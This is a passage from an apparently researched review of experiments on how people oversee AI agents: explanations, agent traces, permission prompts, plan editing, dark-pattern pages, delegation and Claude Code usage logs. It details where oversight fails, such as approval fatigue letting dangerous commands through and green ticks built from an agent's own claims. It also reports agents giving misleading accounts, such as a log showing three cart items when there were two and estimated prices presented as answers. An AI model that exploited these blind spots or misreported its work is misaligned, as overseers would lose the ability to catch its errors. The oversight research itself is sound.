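Another series of experiments found that adding a detail to an agent's stated reason can undo the benefit of giving the reason. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles on three missions of about half an hour each. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a new route six times per mission and was wrong twice. Participants could recognise a wrong suggestion because their commander sent messages about whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. At the same time, they had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer questions.

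One group got only the suggestion. Another also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The last group also got the reason and was told how old the information behind it was, such as one hour.

| What RoboLeader provided | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 46% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 56% |

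Giving the reason raised the catch rate (p = .001), and adding the age lowered it again (p = .016). Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had received no reasons.

The reason probably helped because it told people what to check. If RoboLeader gives fog as its reason and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the suggestion is wrong. The age of the information is harder to use, because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared since. Wright and colleagues describe the decline as a sign that too much access to an agent's reasoning can do harm. But the experiment added only one ambiguous detail, so it can't show that a longer and clearer explanation would do the same harm. The age was also more level 2 information, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that level 3 helped in the vehicle-planning experiments.

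The groups with the two worse displays accepted more wrong suggestions but reported more trust in RoboLeader, so a designer who measured only trust would have chosen one of those displays. In the vehicle-planning experiments, by contrast, trust and decision quality rose together.

In a second experiment, participants could also see the hazards on the alternative route. Reasons then made little difference overall. Among participants who received reasons, those who described themselves as less inclined to rely on machines did better than the others. Without reasons, both kinds of participants did equally well.

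The manager's situation resembles the second experiment if the agent shows her both full records side by side. She can then see that the tax numbers match, so a sentence pointing this out adds little.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that save effort

Outside military simulators, researchers found that explanations often made people more compliant. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

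Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If reading and testing an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will sensibly skip it and accept the answer. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

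The calculation for permission prompts shows how much the time needed for a check can matter. Suppose a wrong merge takes 20 minutes to repair, and the manager catches every wrong merge she checks. If she has to search through old contracts for 4 minutes, a check saves time on average only when the chance of error is above 20%. If the agent shows her the relevant lines of both contracts and she needs only 30 seconds, that threshold falls to 2.5%. When 4% of merges are wrong, only the quick check saves time on average.

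She would still have to open the contracts to check a fluent paragraph about why the accounts belong together, so the paragraph doesn't reduce those 4 minutes and only gives her a reason to skip the check. This would explain why RoboLeader's short reasons helped while many longer explanations in other experiments did not, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This average covers many tasks and kinds of help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Still, designers can't assume that adding a reviewer and an explanation will improve the result.

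### What people miss in a full trace

Most of these experiments used a single recommendation with a short reason. An agent that works for ten minutes on several websites takes dozens of steps, and its trace is far longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can use a web browser, run code and handle files. Its trace contains the plan, every action with a short explanation, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

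In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time, as people might in ordinary work. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

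The errors were small but changed the answer. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the pizza task, the log showed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

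Many participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. This catches an absurd total but can miss a saving based on an invented child's ticket, because the result can look normal. Others had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The right answer wasn't always clear. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the average, one wanted the highest price and one wanted to count only weekends. Another participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and was satisfied. Several changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing a partial result. A reviewer can't use a trace to check whether such a result is correct until they have decided what counts as correct.

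### Shorter summaries of the same work

The participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation version briefly described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked off those the agent had met according to its trace, and listed the agent's assumptions. For example, when it estimated the price of museum memberships, the agent had assumed that the buyer didn't want to bring guests.

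Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished tasks. With each summary they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full trace. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so the study tested the formats without the mistakes that automatic summaries might add.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
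|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The times also include participants describing aloud what they were doing. Participants' written comments about their mistakes are more informative. Most often, they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. It had visited the right kind of website and taken the steps they would have taken themselves.

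A sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried out each step properly. The clean-up agent's flowchart might read "find accounts with the same tax number, compare names, merge", and the manager would probably agree with every step. But the error is in one pair of accounts, which the flowchart doesn't show.

Some people couldn't tell how the specification's list of requirements related to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries. But they liked the assumptions, which showed where the agent could have acted differently. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two summaries made the answer look more certain than it was.

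Participants liked the full trace least on average, but the eight who also ranked the formats by how useful they were for checking put it first. They apparently valued having the details available even though they disliked reading them.

### A redesigned trace and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted.

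Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the redesigned trace and four with an ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
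| Confidence after recognising a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People who recognised a wrong answer did so about 15% faster with the redesigned trace. This is a medium-sized effect, but there were so few participants that the results are also consistent with no time saving. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

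The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the redesigned one. The two additional correct judgements with the redesigned trace came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary one.

The change in confidence is the most worrying result. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one, so low confidence helped identify errors. A company could have asked reviewers to send every case with a confidence rating below 4 to a colleague. With the redesigned trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were about as confident as people who accepted a right one, and the same rule would have caught fewer errors. This estimate is also uncertain, but the researchers' calculation narrowly rules out the possibility that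 confidence in missed errors stayed the same or fell.

The ticks may be partly responsible. A requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported in its own trace that it had met the requirement. One participant said that a tick looks completely certain. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and overlooked errors elsewhere.

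For the clean-up agent, a green tick beside "no merged accounts had different payment terms" should come from a separate program that compares the old records. A tick based on the agent's summary repeats the agent's claim in a more convincing form. Some requirements, such as "both accounts belong to one customer", can't be tested this way, so a designer could leave them unticked and show the two records.

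Participants could use the browser freely, and many of them did the task again themselves. This may have made the two traces seem more alike than they would in daily work, where people would put in less effort. The agent's errors came from actual runs, which makes the study more realistic than one with invented mistakes. But half of the answers were wrong, so participants again had good reason to keep looking for errors.

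### Questions that make people think about a plan

If people accept a plan because it looks reasonable, a designer could make them examine it before they go on. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. One example is asking people to decide before they see the agent's advice. In earlier experiments, the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most tiresome.

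In a study of 214 people, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question about an AI's plan. Each person completed five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. The AI, GPT-4o, supplied a plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), and the draft contained the same error.

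One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. They could select an answer from a list or write their own. Another group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth clicked "Proceed" without answering any. Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

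People who had looked for assumptions overlooked errors least often, and people who had answered the what-if question overlooked them most often, a significant difference (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from the people who had only clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't establish that the assumptions question was better than no question.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the raw figures. In the raw figures, the group asked to look for assumptions was the most accurate of the four. In the model, looking for assumptions reduced the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the group without questions, which would lower a 50% chance of being right to 31%. The model also shows higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show lower accuracy.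 One possible explanation is that the model counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the assumptions question helped considerably, but readers can't rely on that until someone has checked the data.

People's opinions were a poor guide to which question worked. Those who answered both kinds of question rated them more helpful than the other two groups did, but were not significantly better at finding errors. They also found the questions more demanding than the assumptions group did. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred the assumptions question, and several said it gave them a place to start when they didn't know how to judge a long draft. Some found the what-if question more thought-provoking but also more work.

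A question about assumptions seems well suited to the freight accounts. If the clean-up agent's plan includes the step "merge accounts with the same tax number", the manager could ask what the step assumes. One answer is that a company with one tax number wants one account, and she knows a company that doesn't. Asking what would happen if the step failed is less likely to remind her of that company, because the step will work as planned.

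The agent could also state the assumption for her, as in the specification. This takes her less time, but she may overlook the assumption. The two studies tested these approaches separately, so they don't show whether people find more errors when they work out the assumption themselves or when the agent states it.

### Deciding whether to delegate again

The trace studies, the comparison of questions, and the vehicle-planning and convoy experiments measured how well people check a single result. The squad-robot experiment measured prediction. None measured whether an explanation helps people decide what to delegate next time.

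In several of the experiments, participants rated their trust, which was the closest any came to measuring decisions about delegation. But trust was higher in the two convoy groups that made more mistakes, so a high rating doesn't show that someone delegates well. Participants in the first trace study expected to learn, with more time, which tasks Magentic-UI could do and where to concentrate their checks. An hour was too short to test whether the traces would have taught them this.

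An experiment could test this directly by having participants review 50 merges with one of several kinds of explanation, then choose which kinds of merge the agent should do alone in the next 500. The researchers would count the errors that got through and the merges people kept for themselves that the agent would have done correctly. A display that makes each check faster might do badly on this test if it also makes people underestimate how many errors they missed.

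Explanations of single cases don't show how often the agent's rule is wrong. If the manager reads "same tax number" beside 20 merges and agrees with all of them, she can predict very well what the agent will do with the next such pair. But she still needs random audits to find out how many of her customers share a tax number and pay separately.

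## Experiments on approving and delegating subtasks

The reason shown beside a proposed merge helps the manager only if she reads it before she decides. She becomes less likely to read it as the number of permission prompts grows, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. Several experiments have measured how well people approve an agent's actions, correct its plans and choose which work to hand over.

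### One dangerous command in a session of safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people who approve a coding agent's commands. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts for many of its customers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

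Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). With this many testers, the margin of error for the human refusal rate is only about plus or minus two percentage points, so the main uncertainty is how well the result applies to other people and other work.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Approval fatigue is still the most likely explanation, and it fits the older research on vigilance that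 Bainbridge cited.

If the manager's catch rate fell in the same way and the 40 wrong merges were spread evenly over 1,000 prompts, she would stop about two of them, compared with 10 in the made-up example.

### A person and an automated check together

A company might use both safeguards by asking a person to approve the commands that the automated check allows. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the check had allowed.

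| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers added little because they refused only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, versus about 15% of those it blocked.

In the experiment, the dangerous command appeared among many ordinary prompts. Someone who sees only a handful of doubtful commands a day, each with an explanation of the risk, might catch far more of the dangerous ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

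### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers can let it run for hours without interruption. It also commissioned the study and published the results in a product announcement, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved in a test environment could do any harm. Developers who might lose their own files could be more careful, in which case 13.6% is too low for them. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look routine, which would make 13.6% too high. The study can't show which difference matters more.

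The experiment had a more realistic error rate than most of those on explanations and checkpoints, where errors were common. The testers encountered only one dangerous command in a whole session.

The published comparison also omits how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the check catches 89% of those. If it also blocks 1% of safe commands, about 92% of its blocks are false alarms, and even at 0.1%, about half are. Users who mostly see false alarms may start to override the check out of habit, just as they did when approving prompts.

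Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but it doesn't show which safeguard would get more work done safely.

### Editing the plan and approving each step

People can also correct an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations behind today's, and did everyday tasks in a simulation. It wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as setting an alarm.

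Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could respond to each action by approving it, giving the agent feedback or choosing a different action themselves. One group could do both, and another could do neither. The table shows how often each arrangement produced the correct result.

| Task | Agent alone | Person approves steps | Person edits plan | Person does both |
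|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but involvement helped when it let people fix a particular fault. In the currency task, the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out the second exchange. People who could edit the plan could split the step, but people who could only approve actions couldn't add the missing one. In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who approved each step could correct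 that choice. Even so, fewer than a quarter of participants in any group got the right result in either task.

Letting people edit the agent's plan did harm when the plan was already good. The alarm plan was correct, but letting people edit it reduced the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. Editing also lowered the quality of the other two flawless plans and of the plan for the television repair.

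As agents improve, more of their plans will be right before people edit them, so needless edits may become a larger part of the problem. Approving each step may also help less now. Even with a flawless plan, the old model failed in 235 of 717 cases, nearly always because it filled in a detail wrongly or produced no valid action, and current agents probably make fewer of these errors.

In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of participants said they trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right.

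However, their measure of calibrated trust in a plan compares people's answers with an expert rating of the plan, not with the result. It counts trusting the imperfect credit card plan as an error, although the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time. It also counts trusting the flawless Japan plan as good judgement, even though that plan nearly always led to a wrong result. On a second measure, which compares people's trust in the finished work with whether it was correct, participants in all four groups judged correctly in about 65% of cases, so taking part didn't make them better at recognising a bad result.

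People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who took part in either stage were less confident about that stage. Their lower confidence may be appropriate, since the agent was wrong almost half the time.

Participants couldn't go back to the plan once the agent had started carrying it out. One suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then planning again. The manager could do this by letting the clean-up agent try its plan on a copy of 50 records. She would see that it had merged the freight accounts and could change that step before the agent touched the live database.

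### Watching a web agent on manipulative pages

The errors in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment came from the agent, but on the open web a page can also mislead both the agent and the person watching it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data and a page that makes an optional account look compulsory.

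Twenty-two people each went through 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, doing eight themselves and watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or refuse by skipping the task. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulative pages.

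Averaged over the 16 patterns, people who oversaw Operator avoided manipulation 85% of the time, compared with 72% for people working alone. They avoided it more often on ten patterns, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.)

Much of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. In an earlier test by Tang and colleagues, it avoided 11 of the patterns without help and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Averaging the published rates separately for each group shows where the person's judgement mattered.

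| Patterns | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided without help | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 at which Operator asked the user | 33% | 54% |

Supervisors still failed to avoid the manipulation almost half the time on the five patterns where Operator had needed a person. They did worst when a page made registration look compulsory, avoiding the manipulation only 25% of the time, compared with 40% when they worked alone. Each of these percentages is based on only about 11 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

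The study shows that people with a careful agent avoided more manipulation than people without one, but it does not show how much supervision adds to the agent's own caution. The researchers chose Operator because it was the most careful of the six agents they had tested, and a less careful agent would have given the supervisor more to catch.

Participants also avoided some of the manipulation by leaving the task unfinished. They often stopped when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them even when they hadn't recognised the manipulation.

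Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

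The manager could have the same problem if she watches the clean-up agent compare two accounts. She may correctly judge that they belong together but miss a third account for the same customer. A list of the candidates the agent considered would direct her attention beyond the pair it chose.

The participants watched recordings, so they could stop the agent but not correct it. The study therefore can't show whether they would have done better if they had been able to untick a box themselves and let Operator continue.

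### Letting the person or the AI divide the work

Approval and supervision both keep the person involved in the agent's work. A company could instead assign each case to either the person or the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) examined who should assign the cases in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*.

In the first experiment, 449 people recruited online sorted 100 photographs into ten categories. Some could hand any photograph to an image classifier, an AI that estimates how likely each category is to be right. They knew how accurate the AI was overall, but didn't see its answers. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the AI had handed photographs to people.

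| Who classifies the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| Person, who may hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which may hand photographs to a person | 87.0% |

The AI handed over a photograph if it estimated its own chance of being right at below 71.7%, the average for people working alone. The researchers used this rule to combine the AI's answers with those of each of 146 people, and only three people would have made the result worse than the AI's own.

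People who could delegate gained only about two percentage points, which wasn't a significant improvement. They would have done better by giving the AI every photograph. Dividing the work well could have gained them much more, because the person and the AI were each right about different photographs, and at least one of them was right about 89.9% on average.

A second experiment with 453 people tested whether people had delegated badly because they disliked relying on an AI or because they didn't know a good rule for delegating. One group could delegate as before. Another read advice to hand over every photograph they weren't certain about. For the last group, the computer handed over those photographs automatically.

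| | No advice | Rule explained | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs handed to the AI | 13.1% | 34.2% | 33.5% |
| Correct results | 74.8% | 76.7% | 77.5% |

People delegated much more when they knew the rule, so reluctance to delegate wasn't the main problem. But they did no better than the AI alone, and even enforcing the rule improved accuracy by less than three percentage points.

The problem was that people misjudged which photographs they could classify. Their certainty was somewhat informative. When people without advice kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. But for photographs that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, average certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty. The rule depended on people telling hard photographs from very hard ones, but they could only tell easy ones from hard ones.

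Feedback didn't help either. In another experiment, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. Their accuracy and the share of photographs they handed over to the AI were almost the same as in a group without feedback. This is a problem for the model by Greenwood and colleagues, which assumes that people know whether they or the agent would do better in each category. But it may be easier to learn that an agent is bad at freight accounts than that it will fail on a particular photograph.

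The result for delegation by the AI depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, because an overconfident agent would keep many cases that it should hand over. In the first experiment, the AI's average confidence was 76.9%, almost exactly its actual accuracy. When the researchers made the photographs less sharp, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%. Delegation by the AI could still raise accuracy to about 63%, but that figure uses the delegation threshold that turned out to work best.

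Fügener and colleagues also calculated this result from the answers of people who had classified all 100 photographs, not just the hard ones that the AI would have sent them. Seeing only hard photographs might keep people alert, since every case would need them, or it might tire them sooner.

The clean-up agent uses a similar rule when it carries out 900 clear merges and sends the manager 100 doubtful ones. The photograph experiments support this design over having her look through all 1,000 cases and decide which ones she can judge. But if the agent alone chooses what to send her, it controls which decisions she makes. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge this loss of human control. She can limit it by reserving some decisions in advance, for example by having every freight account sent to her even when the agent is 99% confident.

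### How one task affects trust in the next

Whether people delegate also depends on what they expect of the agent. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked these expectations as 240 people moved between three kinds of task with a simulated assistant. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning day trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

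Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right in the next round.

People carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the assistant at the end of a task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Some people may give high ratings to everything, but the assistant's actual accuracy also predicted their starting ratings in the next task when the analysis left out their earlier ratings. Experience with the assistant therefore seems to have caused at least some of the carry-over.

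Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, since the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. But the carry-over can still mislead people when the system's reliability differs between tasks.

Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the manager thinks the agent gets 80% of merges right, as firmly as if she had seen 8 correct merges out of 10. She then checks 10 more and finds 3 correct. Under Bayes' rule, she should combine the two sets and expect 11 out of 20, or 55%, to be right. If she changes her mind only half as much, she will still expect 67.5%.

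An extra 10 points of belief in the assistant raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while an extra 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%, each with the other held constant. People therefore relied on two estimates that may both be wrong. They were slow to revise their beliefs about the assistant, and the photograph experiments suggest that self-confidence is least reliable in hard cases.

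Before seeing the assistant perform a task, participants who scored higher on AI literacy expected it to be slightly more accurate. People who generally trusted automation were also more optimistic.

Biswas and colleagues suggest showing how reliable a system is at each kind of work. For the manager, the screen might show 300 audited phone numbers with no errors and 40 audited merges with four errors. She then wouldn't have to remember both records, but the experiment didn't test whether such a display changes what people delegate. Participants also learned the correct answer after every round, whereas the manager would learn it only if someone audited the merge.

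### A temporary return to manual work

People with accurate beliefs about an automated system may still miss its failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a possible remedy in a flight simulator. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they also had to detect that system's failures. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions.

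Midway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then returned it to the automation. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The control groups left it automated throughout.

All groups were poor at detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then worked manually for 10 minutes detected significantly more failures afterwards. This supports Bainbridge's view that people need to practise a task to supervise it well. But the control groups had no similar change of activity, so a break from monitoring may explain some of the improvement.

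The second group's arrangement is attractive because it interrupts only the people who need it. But to use it, a company has to know who is monitoring poorly, so it has to measure what share of errors each person catches. That might take months if the company waited for enough real errors to accumulate.

The manager could combine this kind of practice with her weekly random audit by judging 20 pairs of customer records by hand every Friday before seeing the agent's decisions.

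Parasuraman and colleagues measured the benefit only over the remainder of a 90-minute experiment, so their result doesn't show whether it would last for months. None of the experiments on approval and delegation described here followed users of AI agents for weeks, and they can't show whether a catch rate of 5% would fall further after a month or recover after a weekend.

A company could measure this by showing the manager a few wrong merges that can't take effect each month, much as the coding study changed only the text of a prompt. If she caught more of them in the months when she also judged records by hand, the Friday sessions would be worth keeping. The company should tell her that it runs these tests, but not when, because a hidden test could make her feel that it was trying to catch her out.

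## Usage data from deployed coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can follow their users for months, which none of these experiments did. Their logs record when a person approves an action, stops the agent or types a new instruction, but not whether she read a command before approving it. Nobody plants errors in this work, so nobody knows how many she missed.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

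Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It divides the work into turns, each of which begins when the agent starts on a request and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat.

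People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic gives one explanation for both trends. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent act without approving each step, interrupting is her main way to stop it.

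A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Suppose experience changes only how often people use auto-approve. If m is the interruption rate with prompts and a the rate without them, then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5% and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9%, so m = 1% and a = 21%.

If auto-approve alone explained why experienced users interrupt more, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when using it. That seems high, although the calculation is rough: Anthropic doesn't publish separate interruption rates for turns with and without auto-approve, and the calculation treats shares of sessions as shares of turns. Experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons as well. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks or be better at noticing when the agent needs help.

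Experienced users may also be a different group of people from new users. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to leave the agent alone from the beginning, and people who had a bad experience with it may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Following the same people from their first sessions would separate learning from selection, but the published curves don't do this.

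At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect people finding the setting they wanted. Using an agent for 750 sessions makes someone familiar with it but doesn't show her how reliable it is.

### Why people and agents stop the work

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the reasons why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common ones were:

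| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
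| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, who interrupted in 9% of turns, they supplied context or a correction in about 3%. A rising interruption rate can therefore mean that users are paying closer attention or that they are losing patience with a slow agent.

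Nearly half of the agent's stops were to clarify what the user wanted, because the request was vague or could be met in several ways. These clarification requests leave the user a decision she might not have known existed.

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more as complexity increased, but the rise was slower, so on complex tasks the agent stopped itself more often than people stopped it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company adds that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the numbers.

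In independent logs, by contrast, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

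Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising and don't explain it. Developers who publish their logs may give more precise instructions, so the agent has less to ask about. The sessions in these logs are also mostly more recent than Anthropic's, and the two studies may count questions differently. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't assume that an agent will ask its staff questions as often as Anthropic's logs suggest.

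In the public logs, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Only about a tenth of these objections were interruptions, so interruption rates miss most of the pushback. A language model identified the objections, after the researchers had tested it against labels from human experts. At least in this group, users exercised control mostly by correcting the agent after it had stopped, when some of its actions might already be hard to reverse.

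### Who decides what to do and how to do it

Besides stopping an agent, people can influence its work by making decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and Claude Code shared decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It classified each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attributed it to the person or the agent.

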